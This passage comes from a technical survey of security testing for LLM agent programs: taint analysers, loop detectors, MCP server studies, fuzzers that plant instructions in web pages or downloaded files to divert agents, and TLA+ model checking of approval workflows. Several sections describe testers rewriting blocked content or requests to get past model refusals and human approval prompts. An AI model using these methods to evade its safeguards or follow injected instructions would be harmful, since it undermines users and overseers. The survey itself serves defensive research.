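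The most worrying source in this program is the web page that the search tool fetches. AgentFlow's data-flow graph includes the link from the search tool back to ResearchAgent, and from there the page's text can follow the same route to the email. But the query starts only from prompts, so the report wouldn't list the page as a source. An auditor could write another query that starts from tool results.

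The approval step doesn't remove the finding either, because Wang and colleagues' query requires only that execution can get from the agent to the tool, and a path through an approval step counts. This is defensible, since an approval setting may lead to a function that approves everything automatically. But a program with careful human approval and a program with none would both appear in the results, and someone would have to separate them. The graph already contains the information needed to do this.

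### What AgentFlow found in 5,399 projects

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub that used one of the five frameworks. AgentFlow flagged 238 of them (4.4%) and reported 4,357 findings, about 18 per flagged project. The most common risk was sending data outside the program (129 projects), followed by file access (74).

The share of flagged projects varies a great deal by framework.

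| Framework | Constructs modelled | Of these, for data flow | Projects | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 27 | 3 | 3,823 | 133 (3.5%) |
| CrewAI | 15 | 4 | 947 | 10 (1.1%) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 48 | 12 | 442 | 63 (14.3%) |
| LlamaIndex | 22 | 7 | 146 | 27 (18.5%) |
| Semantic Kernel | 31 | 6 | 41 | 5 (12.2%) |

AgentFlow models the fewest data-flow constructs for the two frameworks with the lowest shares, so it may miss more of their paths. Five frameworks are too few to tell whether this explains the low shares, and developers may also use the frameworks for different kinds of programs. The shares therefore don't show that CrewAI programs are the safest.

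Two of the paper's authors judged 73 of 100 sampled findings to be correct. In 25 of the 27 errors, AgentFlow had overestimated how dangerous the tool was: 13 of these tools could read files but not change them, seven made read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators. Describing the sinks in more detail would fix most of these errors. But a tool that only reads files can still be harmful, because an agent that can also send email may leak what it reads.

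A further check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no findings from AgentFlow showed that it had missed a risk in nine. Most of the misses were due to code that departs from the frameworks' usual patterns, such as a developer's own wrapper around a command, tools attached while the program runs, and some of LangGraph's ways of connecting tools to shared state.

AgentFlow's recall can't be calculated from the 9-in-100 figure alone, because it also depends on how many agents were left unflagged, which the study doesn't report. Suppose AgentFlow had flagged 1,000 agents, 730 of them correctly. If it had left 5,000 agents with powerful tools unflagged, and 9% of those had a risk, it would have missed 450 and its recall would be 62%. With 20,000 unflagged agents, it would have missed 1,800 and its recall would be 29%. The 9% is also uncertain, because with a sample of this size the true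 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%.

### AgentSecGraph starts from the operation

Cui's AgentSecGraph takes the opposite approach. It first finds every sensitive operation in the code, such as a file write or a shell command, and then collects evidence about each one. It records whether the code exposes the operation to an agent, where the operation's input comes from, whether that input can affect the operation, whether data crosses a trust boundary on the way, what privileges the operation has, what guards are visible, and what effect it would have outside the program.

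Most links in this record have names beginning with "may". A `may_guard` link, for example, means the analyser found something that looks like a check but hasn't determined whether it works. This wording is more cautious than AgentFlow's, and it makes the output more a set of notes for a reviewer than a list of flaws.

The notes are patchy. Cui's scan found 23,866 operations in 67 repositories. The analyser found a possible guard for 3,075 of them (13%), explicit evidence of an agent framework for only 749 (3%), and no evidence about privileges for any. It connected 84% of file writes to a source, but only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser actions. Cui warns against reading these percentages as differences in risk. AgentSecGraph traces data only within a small area of code. A file name often arrives as a parameter of the function that writes the file, whereas a call to an external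 tool probably depends more on links that the framework makes elsewhere.

Cui also tested whether the full record preserves more context than simpler ones. On nine cases from two repositories, the full record kept 41 of 45 pieces of relevant information, while a record of the operation alone kept nine. The operation was one of the five pieces counted in each case, so the operation-only record was certain to keep nine. The result confirms that AgentSecGraph stores what Cui designed it to store, but provides little evidence about how well it finds vulnerabilities.

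### Why the totals can't be compared

AgentSecGraph and AgentFlow count different things, so their headline numbers don't show that AgentSecGraph is more sensitive or that it raises more false alarms.

| Tool | What it counts | Total | How people checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintP2X | A path from a model's reply to a sink | 101 in 75 projects | Developers confirmed 7 of 40 submitted issues |
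| AgentFlow | A prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool that the prompt can influence | 4,357 in 238 projects | Two authors accepted 73 of 100 sampled findings |
| AgentSecGraph | A sensitive operation, whether or not an agent can reach it | 23,866 in 65 repositories | A separate set of 22 reproduced behaviours contained one confirmed vulnerability |

Of Cui's 67 repositories, 65 contained at least one sensitive operation, which isn't surprising because nearly every substantial program reads or writes files. A prompt that can influence a sensitive tool through a recognised framework construct is much rarer. Cui's count of operations also can't be converted into AgentFlow's count of findings. One email tool in AgentFlow's graph might contain a dozen of Cui's operations, and one operation might appear in several of AgentFlow's findings if several prompts could influence it.

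The standards of proof differ even more. Wang and colleagues call their 73 accepted findings vulnerabilities, but the two authors only read the source code to check them. Cui's process also considers guards and intended use, and it ruled out 20 of the 22 reproduced behaviours. Many of AgentFlow's 73 findings would probably fail the same process, though nobody has tried it. An auditor would do better to start from AgentFlow's output and use Cui's procedure to decide what to report.

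### Loops that nothing stops

An agent can also do damage without any data reaching a conventional sink. If nothing stops its loop of model and tool calls, the owner keeps paying for them. This happened to the OpenClaw user whose agent retried a task overnight. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by another team from the Wuhan group, presents IAL-Scan, an analyser for finding such loops before anyone runs the program.

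Frameworks already offer limits, such as a maximum number of turns, but a limit may not apply to the loop that needs it. In one of the study's examples, a wrapper in the open-source project Bisheng keeps calling a model for as long as the model calls tools. Each web search adds to the conversation, so each model call has a longer input than the last. The code contains a `break` statement, but it ends only an inner loop. The outer loop ends only when the model stops calling tools, and nothing forces it to stop.

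IAL-Scan builds a graph much like AgentFlow's, including the links that frameworks create implicitly, and finds groups of steps from which execution can return to its starting point. A text search wouldn't be precise enough, since searching for `while` would find far too many loops and searching for a missing limit would find too few. IAL-Scan keeps the groups that repeat something costly or keep adding to stored data. It then determines what controls whether each loop continues and whether any fixed limit covers the entire loop. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit. Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 by default) removes candidates that look harmless.

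On 6,549 Python repositories, this process produced 340 candidates and, from those, 74 reports. Two authors confirmed 68 of the reports, in 47 projects, for a precision of 92%. The most common patterns were uncapped retries (17), uncapped tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). For example, an assistant published by NVIDIA called the model again whenever it received an empty reply, with no limit on how often. All six false alarms were real loops with a limit that was hard to see, such as a framework's default maximum of three iterations.

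Hou and colleagues also reviewed extra reports from two other AI-based methods and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. If it missed no others, its recall would be 68 out of 75, or 91%, but the true figure is probably lower. The comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so any loop in the other 6,285 projects would have gone unnoticed. The study also treats the 266 candidates that the language model discarded as false alarms, although the manual review it describes covered the reports that remained.

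The language model is the least stable part. Three runs of the analysis produced the same 340 candidates, but the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the filter, the tool kept only 41 confirmed loops and produced 136 reports instead of 74. A team using such a tool would benefit from keeping the full list of candidates, since 340 across thousands of projects is few enough for people to read.

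Whether an unbounded loop is a security flaw depends on who can start it. A stranger who can send a request that keeps the agent busy can run up a bill or block other users. If only the owner can use the agent, the same loop is an expensive bug. IAL-Scan analyzes the code, so an auditor still has to find out how people reach the program.

### Looking inside MCP servers

AgentFlow represents an MCP server as a single node because the server's code usually belongs to someone else. A path that ends at the email server could therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on code that AgentFlow never examined. Several large-scale studies have examined the code of MCP servers or the descriptions that servers give to models.

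The model reads tool descriptions when choosing a tool, so an attacker can hide instructions for it there. This is called tool poisoning. Wallarm, a security company, cites a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues that scanned 1,899 servers and found some form of tool poisoning in about 5.5%. These servers are malicious, which is a different problem from a flaw in a well-meant server.

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers built without malicious intent. In 43 of the vulnerabilities (81%), untrusted input reached a sensitive operation, which is the kind of flaw taint analysis is designed to detect. That is encouraging for these methods, but the figure covers only reported flaws, which may be the easiest to find.

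One example is Markdownify, a server that fetches a web page and converts it to plain text. At first it checked only that the address wasn't empty, so it could fetch pages from a private network. The developers added a check for private addresses, but a user then pointed out that it could be bypassed. A taint analyser that treated any check for private addresses as sufficient would have stopped reporting the vulnerability after this fix, even though it was still there.

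Shi and colleagues also propose a different repair, which adds security warnings to the tool's description and has the model review its call before making it. In their tests, attacks succeeded 0.13% of the time with this defence. But it leaves the faulty code in place, so its protection depends on the model continuing to follow the warnings.

*ToFu* (2026), a study by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, the University of Montpellier and Dartmouth College, reports the largest set of new findings in this area. The researchers tested 3,405 tools from 273 repositories and verified 253 bugs in 118 servers, or 43% of the repositories. In an October 2026 article, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, Divya (2026) adds that the bugs affected 343 tools, about 10% of those tested, so some bugs must affect more than one.

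ToFu found these bugs by fuzzing rather than taint analysis. It derives its tests from each tool's description. If a tool is described as reading files only from one folder, ToFu checks whether it rejects a path outside that folder. This partly addresses the difficulty with authorization flaws, because a description records at least some of what the owners intended. However, descriptions often record little of this. Among the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined, 65% of the descriptions covered only what the tool does, and 7% mentioned any security restriction, although parameter descriptions usually included some constraint.

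The news report's term, "vulnerabilities", is also slightly stronger than the study's. *ToFu* describes a search for "security and correctness bugs", and an attacker can't always exploit a tool that behaves differently from its description. Divya notes that the study did not confirm exploitation in every affected deployment.

Data-flow graphs can also help find vulnerabilities missed by testing each tool separately. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu and Nan, 2026) points out that one tool may store data that another later uses as input, so a dangerous path can exist even if each tool passes its own tests. AgentFlow can represent such a path when the data goes through a session or memory object it recognises. If one tool writes an ordinary file that another reads, the connection lies inside the tools' own code, and Wang and colleagues say AgentFlow would need to be combined with conventional data-flow analysis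 to follow it.

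## Testing running agents with generated inputs

A data-flow analyser can report that text from a web page might reach a shell command. Fuzzing tests whether it does by running the program with generated inputs. With agents, the result also depends on the language model's output, which can vary, so the same test can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

### How greybox fuzzing works

A fuzzer starts from a few working inputs, called seeds. It makes small random changes to them, runs the program on each altered copy and checks for failures, usually crashes. A blackbox fuzzer collects no other information from a run. A greybox fuzzer adds a little recording code (instrumentation) to the program, typically to note which branches each input exercises. If an altered input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps that input as a new seed. Over many runs, the inputs reach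 code deeper in the program, without the fuzzer having any information about the program's purpose.

Testing with generated inputs works very well on ordinary software. OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects, according to *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026). If the tester already knows which operation is dangerous, directed greybox fuzzing can target it by favouring the seed inputs whose runs got closest to that line of code.

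### Why agents are hard to fuzz

Random changes suit structured data such as image files, where altering one byte may make the program run new code. Changing a few letters in an English request usually produces a typo that the model ignores or nonsense that it rejects. Fuzzers for agents have to change a request's meaning, so most use a language model to write the changes.

Branch coverage is also a poor guide, because an agent may run nearly the same code whether it reads a file or overwrites one, even though the consequences are very different. VeriGrey records the sequence of tool calls instead. It prioritizes seeds that led the agent to call a new tool, follow one tool with another for the first time, or produce a new sequence. VeriGrey tests whether text planted in an agent's environment can divert the agent from the user's task. With GPT-4.1 as the model, it got agents to complete 70.7%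 of the planted tasks at least once, compared with 59.6% when the tool-call feedback was removed. On the hardest tasks, which take more steps, removing the feedback halved the rate from 43.3% to 21.6%.

Crashes don't help much in detecting flaws either. Most agents are Python or TypeScript programs, and they can run an attacker's command without crashing or raising an error. The fuzzer needs some other rule, called an oracle, for deciding whether a run has exposed a flaw.

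Fuzzing an agent is also slow and expensive. A conventional fuzzer may run thousands of inputs a second, but an agent has to wait for a model, often several times per request, and each reply costs money. VeriGrey's budget was 100 runs per user task. With so few runs, a fuzzer can't rely on chance to find a flaw that appears only after four tool calls in the right order.

### How AgentFuzz aims at a dangerous operation

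*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which it describes as the first fuzzer for taint-style flaws in agents. AgentFuzz begins similarly to LLMSmith, a different team's tool that traced call chains back from dangerous functions. It uses CodeQL to find sinks from a prepared list, then follows their callers backwards. These chains often stop early because the framework calls tools indirectly.

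For each chain, AgentFuzz gives a language model only the names in the chain. The model infers what the component does and writes a starting prompt, phrased as an ordinary request, that should lead the agent to use it. The names are enough because a developer who writes, for example, a document search with a permission check will probably give it a descriptive name, partly to help the agent's model choose the right tool.

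After running a prompt, AgentFuzz scores its progress:

score = 0.5 × semantic score + 0.5 × distance score − penalty

A language model assigns the semantic score, from 0 to 10, by comparing the methods that ran with the methods in the target chain. The distance score is 1 divided by the number of steps from the nearest executed code to the sink, or 0 if the analyser found no route. The penalty is 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already chosen this prompt, plus 0.1 for each time it has chosen any prompt for the same chain.

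Suppose prompt A has a semantic score of 9 and came within two steps of the sink. AgentFuzz has chosen it once before, and has chosen prompts for that chain three times. Its score is 4.5 + 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.3, or 4.25. Prompt B, for the same chain, has a semantic score of 4, no known route and no previous selections, so it scores 2 − 0.3, or 1.7, and AgentFuzz chooses A. Each further choice of A lowers A's score by 0.3 and B's by only 0.1, so if no better prompt appears, AgentFuzz chooses B after 13 more attempts on A. With these settings, the distance score can add at most half a point, against five for the semantic score, so it matters mainly when prompts' scores are otherwise close.

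AgentFuzz then changes the chosen prompt in one of two ways, using a separate language model call to choose between them. If the agent used the wrong component, a language model rewrites the request, with a record of earlier attempts so that it doesn't repeat them. If the agent used the right component but a condition in the code stopped it from going further, AgentFuzz finds a value that satisfies the condition. To do this, it runs the component on real values while also recording them as formulas, solves the formulas with a constraint solver, and puts the solution into the part of the prompt that supplied the original value.

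Once a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and reports a vulnerability only if that value arrives at the sink.

### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues used the fuzzer AgentFuzz to test 20 open-source agents that offer a web service, including AutoGPT, Dify and LangFlow. Both the fuzzer and the agents used GPT-4o, now an old model. AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each of 828 places where the code calls a sink. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, and all 34 were real. The paper's abstract and results table give the number of CVEs as 23, but a later passage gives it as 27.

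The search took 69 CPU hours. Liu and colleagues report an average of 122 minutes "to discover a vulnerability", which is the total time divided by the 34 vulnerabilities found, so it includes time spent on agents where AgentFuzz found nothing. The model cost at most $6.90 per agent at January 2025 prices, which comes to about $4 per vulnerability. These figures exclude the work of installing and instrumenting each agent by hand, which probably cost more.

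On the same agents, LLMSmith found 10 of the 34 vulnerabilities and produced 332 false alarms, for a precision of 2.9%. This seems to count LLMSmith's call chains before anyone tested them, so it reflects the precision of static call chains alone better than that of LLMSmith's full process. Of the 25 flaws that LLMSmith missed, 16 involved sinks that weren't on its list, and a longer list would have caught them. The other nine involved indirect calls, which are harder for any static tool to handle.

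AgentFuzz's published recall of 97% is much less reliable than its precision, because AgentFuzz itself found 34 of the 35 known flaws used to calculate it. A review of 83 randomly chosen sink calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged gives better evidence. In 78, users couldn't control the data, in four a strict check protected the sink, and one was a real vulnerability. If the same proportion of all 794 unflagged calls was vulnerable, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws and its recall was about 78%. But the sample contained only one missed flaw, so the recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

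Disabling parts of AgentFuzz shows where its results came from.

| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Scoring by distance alone | 27 |
| Random choice of which prompt to change | 26 |
| Starting prompts only, with no changes | 25 |
| Stock starting prompts instead of tailored ones | 19 |

The starting prompts alone found 25 of the 34 flaws, each with a single targeted request. The other nine required the fuzzing loop, and many of them had conditions in the code that a plain request didn't satisfy.

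### Flaws that need several tools

AgentFuzz aims each search at one component, whereas Wu, Nan and colleagues built ChainFuzzer to find flaws that arise when one tool's output becomes another's input. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes the contents to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable, but together they let whoever wrote the downloaded material run a program on the user's machine.

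ChainFuzzer would start at the end of this workflow, with the execution tool. That tool counts as a sink because its input can influence a dangerous call inside it, whereas a tool that always runs the same fixed command wouldn't qualify. ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that could feed the sink. It links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, as when a search returns an address that the download tool takes. It links them indirectly if one can store data that the other later reads or runs, as with the tool that writes the file and the tool that executes it. Many of the resulting chains are technically possible but make no sense as a task, so ChainFuzzer uses a language model to discard them.

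Next, ChainFuzzer needs a request that makes the agent carry out the chain. A language model drafts one, the agent runs it, and ChainFuzzer compares the recorded tool calls with the intended chain. If they differ, for example because the agent tried to run the file before writing it, the language model edits only the part of the request that went wrong. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row.

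In the last step, ChainFuzzer places test content where outside data enters the chain, here the downloaded material, and checks what happens at the sink. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the test content and tries again. For code execution, the content has to reach the dangerous call and have a visible effect. The standard for shell commands is weaker, because the content only has to reach the call.

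The requests were the least reliable part. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the first draft of the request and 95% with the repaired version. Only 9.5% of first drafts worked five times in a row. A tester who wrote one sensible request for each chain and ran it once would have missed most of the chains these agents can complete.

### How far to trust 365 findings

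Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 projects with 998 tools in total. The projects include OpenClaw, AutoGPT, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the agents used GPT-5.1. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 chains, produced stable requests for 2,213 and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the projects. Of the vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool. The test content came from the user for 225 of the 365 and from outside material, such as a web page, for the other 140.

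ChainFuzzer's search took 68 hours and 121 million tokens, or about 331,000 tokens per finding. That is fewer than AgentFuzz's 406,000 or so per finding, but ChainFuzzer used almost nine times as many tokens per project.

| Version of ChainFuzzer | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 365 |
| No changes to test content that the model blocks | 132 |
| No repair of requests | 96 |
| No chains of tools | 63 |

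The last row is less informative than it looks because ChainFuzzer classed exactly 63 of its findings as single-tool flaws. Removing the chains only removed the other 302.

Wu and colleagues conclude that testing one tool at a time would miss most vulnerabilities. It would miss most of the routes to them, but the code contains fewer faults than routes. ChainFuzzer identified 199 sink tools, so some of its 365 findings must share a sink tool, and a single repair could remove several findings. The number of routes also grows quickly. For example, five ways of fetching text and three ways of saving it give 15 routes to the same execution tool.

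A larger doubt is whether all 365 findings are vulnerabilities. Several of these projects, including OpenClaw, run commands or code on purpose, and OpenClaw's maintainers accept only a narrow range of prompt injection reports. The 225 findings where the user supplies the test content are serious if strangers can use the agent, but much less serious if the user owns the machine. The paper reports no CVE numbers or developers' responses, so readers can't tell how many findings the maintainers would accept.

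The requests are also unusual because they tell the agent step by step which tools to use. If the agent stops to ask for approval, ChainFuzzer revises the request to try to avoid this. An ordinary user who wants a bug fixed would write a vaguer request and might refuse approval. A confirmed run therefore shows that the chain is possible in that version of the agent, with that model and those permissions, but not how often an attacker could get an unsuspecting user's agent to follow it.

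Even so, multi-tool flaws exist. In a manual check of the 200 sampled chains, 183 had a real dependency at every link, and an agent that fetches, saves and runs a stranger's code is dangerous even if each tool works as designed. Wu and colleagues recommend checking data where it enters a sensitive tool and recording where each value came from, so that a later tool can reject text from the web.

### Fuzzing MCP servers and resource use

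*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard of proof to MCP servers. It first used static analysis to find suspicious data flows and identify which tool contained each one. It then connected the server to a test agent and refined requests much as AgentFuzz does, using separate changes to reach the right tool and to get data through it. Its main scan counted a finding only if the agent called the intended tool, the test data reached the sink and the operation had an observable effect. It also excluded tools whose stated purpose is to run commands, which would have ruled out some of ChainFuzzer's findings.

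Across 39,884 repositories, VIPER-MCP confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. One was in a server for managing project messages. One of the server's tools took a project number from a web address and used it in a file path without checking that it was a number, so the path could lead outside the intended folder.

In a separate test, VIPER-MCP missed 7.7% of 130 vulnerable servers (about ten) and raised no false alarms on 130 safe ones. But 67 of the vulnerable servers were included because VIPER-MCP had previously found their flaws. If it found all of those again, it missed about 16% of the 63 servers whose flaws other people had discovered.

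VIPER-MCP's 106 vulnerabilities amount to one for every 376 repositories, whereas *ToFu* verified bugs in 43% of the 273 repositories it tested. The studies had different aims, since VIPER-MCP covers three types of injection flaw and ToFu also counts tools that don't match their descriptions. Even so, VIPER-MCP's total doesn't show that the other 39,000 or so servers are safe.

All of these tests ran on copies of the code, but a live server may have different settings. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers on the public internet. It confirmed 640 servers, audited 414 of them, and registered 68 vulnerabilities as GitHub advisories.

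Fuzzers can look for excessive resource use as well as injection. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents AgentDoS, which analyzes how an agent acquires and releases resources, then generates requests that push it to use too much. It found 36 new denial-of-service flaws in 16 of 20 agents, and 15 of the flaws have CVE numbers. This complements the static search for endless loops, because a running test can measure what a request consumes.

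### Testing the framework's own code

The fuzzers described so far reach a framework's code through an agent, so they test only the parts that the agent uses. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) calls framework functions directly and tested 612 of them in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI.

It is hard to tell a bug from a bad test. These frameworks check their inputs strictly, so most random inputs produce a Python error that only means the test was wrong. Some bugs produce no error at all. In LlamaIndex, for example, a function that should have stored each fact once kept adding duplicates, because it saved facts as one type of Python object and searched for them as another.

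LogicHunter uses declared types, documentation and examples from real projects to write tests with unusual but permitted inputs. Each test has an expected result, such as "storing the same fact twice should leave one copy". When a test fails, an AI agent investigates by reading the source and documentation and running more code. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four separate investigations agree.

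This process found 40 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Eight caused an unexpected error, and the other 32 were silent. Four existing test generators reported none. Two look for hard crashes, such as memory errors, which are very unlikely in pure Python code, and the other two are designed to cover code rather than find bugs. Long and colleagues examined 506 of the more promising failures from these tools and found only one real bug, so better judgement of which failures were bugs would not have been enough to make the tools effective.

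The 40 bugs are general programming errors, and few would interest an attacker. But the method suits one kind of security flaw that reviewers found hard to notice. LangChain omitted a step when saving data, so an ordinary dictionary containing a reserved key might not be an ordinary dictionary after being saved and loaded. A test that checked this and happened to use the reserved key would have failed. LogicHunter tested a mid-2025 version of LangChain's core library that still had this flaw, but the published results don't describe it.

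*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested code that many agents share, the official Python and TypeScript libraries for the Model Context Protocol. It compared the protocol's specification with what the libraries enforce, and confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one. For example, one field should hold a number from 0 to 1, but the Python library accepted 1,001.

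Both libraries had passed all 42 applicable checks in the protocol's own test suite. Those tests mostly send valid messages, so they don't show how a library handles invalid ones. A test client built on the same library can also block a malformed message before sending it, so Sun and colleagues sent some messages without using the library.

They also had to discard many of their own candidates. Of the 44 that came from mechanically comparing data formats, 27 survived a test against the real code. Of the 39 a language model suggested after reading the rules and parts of the code, only five survived. In many cases, the "missing" check existed somewhere the model hadn't looked.

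A gap like this isn't necessarily a vulnerability. All 32 public servers the team tried accepted two malformed web addresses during the opening exchange. But when the team sent a malformed identifier in a working request, 15 of the 21 servers that supported such requests rejected it, because their developers, or other code they used, had added a check that the library lacked.

### How a different model changes the result

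Testing a library directly gives the same result each time. A test run through an agent covers both the code and the model, so its results can change when the model does, even if the code stays the same. VeriGrey's results on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks, give some idea of this effect.

| Model | Planted tasks completed, VeriGrey | Planted tasks completed, blackbox fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
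| GPT-4.1 | 70.7% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.7% | 67.6% |

In each test the same model ran both the agent and the fuzzer, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, the lowest of the three, could mean that it resisted planted instructions or that it was bad at writing them. The blackbox scores for GPT-4.1 and Gemini are almost equal, which suggests that part of the gap in their VeriGrey scores came from how well each model used the tool's feedback. Zhang and colleagues also tried variants of ten malicious OpenClaw skills. All ten succeeded with Kimi K2.5 and nine with Claude Opus 4.6, too small a difference to rank the models.

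A model's refusals can hide a flaw in the code without removing it. ChainFuzzer confirmed 132 vulnerabilities with its original test content and 233 more only after changing the form of the content the model had blocked. The tools were the same in both cases. AgentFuzz avoided most refusals by using harmless test values, so Liu and colleagues checked by hand whether a harmful value would also get through. It did for all 34 flaws, but for 14 of them they first had to get around the model's own caution or the developer's instructions to it.

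They noticed that agent developers often rely on such instructions where a check in the code would do. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, told its planning model to reject requests that might be risky. How well that works depends on the model, which a provider can replace overnight. A more careful replacement can also make a repair harder to verify, because if the code and the model both changed, a failed attack doesn't show which change stopped it. Neither the AgentFuzz team nor the ChainFuzzer team reports repeating its search with a different model in the agents.

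### What silence leaves open

When a fuzzer finds nothing, the code may be safe, or the fuzzer may have missed a flaw by chance. Wu and colleagues ran trials on flaws they had already confirmed, and with the original test content, only 10% of trials on command-injection flaws succeeded. If each trial had an independent 10% chance of success, five trials would all fail 59% of the time, and a tester would need 29 trials to bring the chance of missing the flaw below 5%. Success rates vary between flaws, so those with lower rates would need more trials.

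More trials don't help if the test environment prevents the flaw from appearing. A request to an internal address will fail if the test machine blocks outgoing connections, and a tool that needs a password will stop before reaching the dangerous code. Some programs never reach the testing stage, which partly explains AgentFuzz's poor result in the comparison with TaintP2X.

A testing method also cannot find some flaws, however long it runs. The one flaw that AgentFuzz missed in the check of 83 sink calls was in Devika, an AI programming assistant. Devika stored text from one message and passed it to a dangerous operation only when the user sent another message in the same session. AgentFuzz tests one prompt at a time, so it never sent the second message. ChainFuzzer follows stored data from tool to tool, but it runs each chain from a single request, so it might well have missed this flaw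 too.

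## What formal models can prove

More trials lower the chance that a fuzzer has missed a flaw, but never to zero. Model checking removes this uncertainty by examining every state a system can reach. This is practical only for small, finite systems, so someone first has to write a simplified model of the program or extract one from its code. The result is certain for the model, but applies to the real program only as far as the model matches it.

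### Checking a small workflow

Suppose an agent drafts emails, a person reviews each one, and the agent then sends it. The tool that sends email is sensitive and must never run before a person has approved. A state is everything the model records at one moment, which here means the current step (draft, review, send or end) and whether a person has approved. A transition is a permitted move from one state to another. Here are two versions of the workflow:

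```
Passing:   draft → review
           review → send      (reviewer approves)
           review → draft     (reviewer rejects)
           send → end

Failing:   the same, plus
           review → send      (no answer for an hour)
```

Four steps, each with or without approval, give eight conceivable states. A model checker starts from the first state and follows every transition until it finds no new states. In the passing version, it reaches only four: drafting without approval, reviewing without approval, sending with approval, and finished with approval.

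The rule about approval is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. In words, whenever the agent is sending, a person has approved. In symbols:

G (send → approved)

G means "at every point in every run", and the arrow means "if the first holds, so does the second". This notation is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Its other operators include F ("eventually") and U ("until"). The property holds in the passing version because none of its four reachable states involves sending without approval.

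The failing version has a timeout, which a developer might add so that a busy reviewer can't hold up an email forever. The timeout lets the agent reach the send step without approval, so the checker reports a counterexample, a path that breaks the property. Here the path is draft, review, no answer for an hour, send. A tester who always answered within the hour would never see this failure.

The checker treats every permitted transition as possible, so it doesn't have to predict what the language model will do. The result therefore also covers a language model that an attacker has misled, provided the runtime limits the agent to the permitted transitions.

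### What OpenClaw modelled

OpenClaw's developers wrote their models in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and transitions. *AgentRFC* (2026) explains that a TLA+ specification defines the starting states, the permitted next steps, and invariants, which are properties that must hold in every reachable state. A program called TLC then explores a finite version of the specification.

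OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 that should fail. The checks cover the parts of the system that the developers consider riskiest.

| Area | What the passing models should establish |
|---|---|
| Exposed gateways | A token or password blocks attackers who lack it when the gateway accepts outside connections |
| Command approval | Commands on a connected machine need an allowlist entry and, if the owner has configured it, a live approval that nobody can reuse |
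| Pairing, which controls who may message the bot directly | Requests expire, and the number waiting stays under a limit |
| Group chats | An unauthorized control command can't get around the rule that users must mention the bot |
| Incoming events | OpenClaw doesn't process a message twice when a chat provider resends it |
| Routing and sessions | Direct messages from different people stay separate unless the owner's settings combine them |

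The last row depends on the settings. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages in one session, on the assumption that they come from a single owner. An owner who shares the bot with others has to choose a setting that isolates sessions, because the check gives no protection without it.

The checks that should fail use deliberately broken models. One such model covers the limit on pairing requests. Suppose the limit is three, two requests are waiting, and two more arrive together. The broken model counts the waiting requests and adds a new one in separate steps, so it can do the count for both new requests before adding either, which leaves four in the queue. TLC should find this order of events. The correct model counts and adds in a single step, so the queue is already full when the second new request is checked.

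These broken versions matter because a check can pass for a bad reason. If someone modelling the email workflow left out every transition into the send step, a check that the agent never sends without approval would pass only because the agent could never send. Removing the approval requirement and rerunning the check would expose the mistake, because the check would still pass when it should fail. But each broken model tests only whether a check can detect one kind of error.

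OpenClaw's developers describe their formal models as "not a proof that OpenClaw is secure in all respects". The models are separate from the TypeScript code and may no longer match it. The checks don't run automatically when the code changes, so a developer could break a modelled rule without triggering a warning.

The person running TLC also has to limit what it explores. If each sender can be in one of four states, three senders produce 64 combinations and ten produce more than a million. Two overlapping requests are enough to show the pairing error, but an error that needed four would not appear in a model with three. The university course notes *Specifying Systems in TLA+* describe the result of such a check as high confidence, not a total absence of bugs. A mathematical proof can remove these limits. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes AI agents that use TLC's counterexamples to improve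 a proposed invariant and then write a proof, which a separate proof checker, TLAPS, verifies.

According to the latest version of the page, the repository that held OpenClaw's models is not publicly reachable, and readers should ask the maintainers for its location. Another copy, OpenClaw's *Formal verification*, reports that GitHub returns "Repository not found". Until the models are available again, nobody outside the project can repeat the 18 checks to confirm that they still pass, or see how detailed the models are.

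### Extracting the model from an agent program

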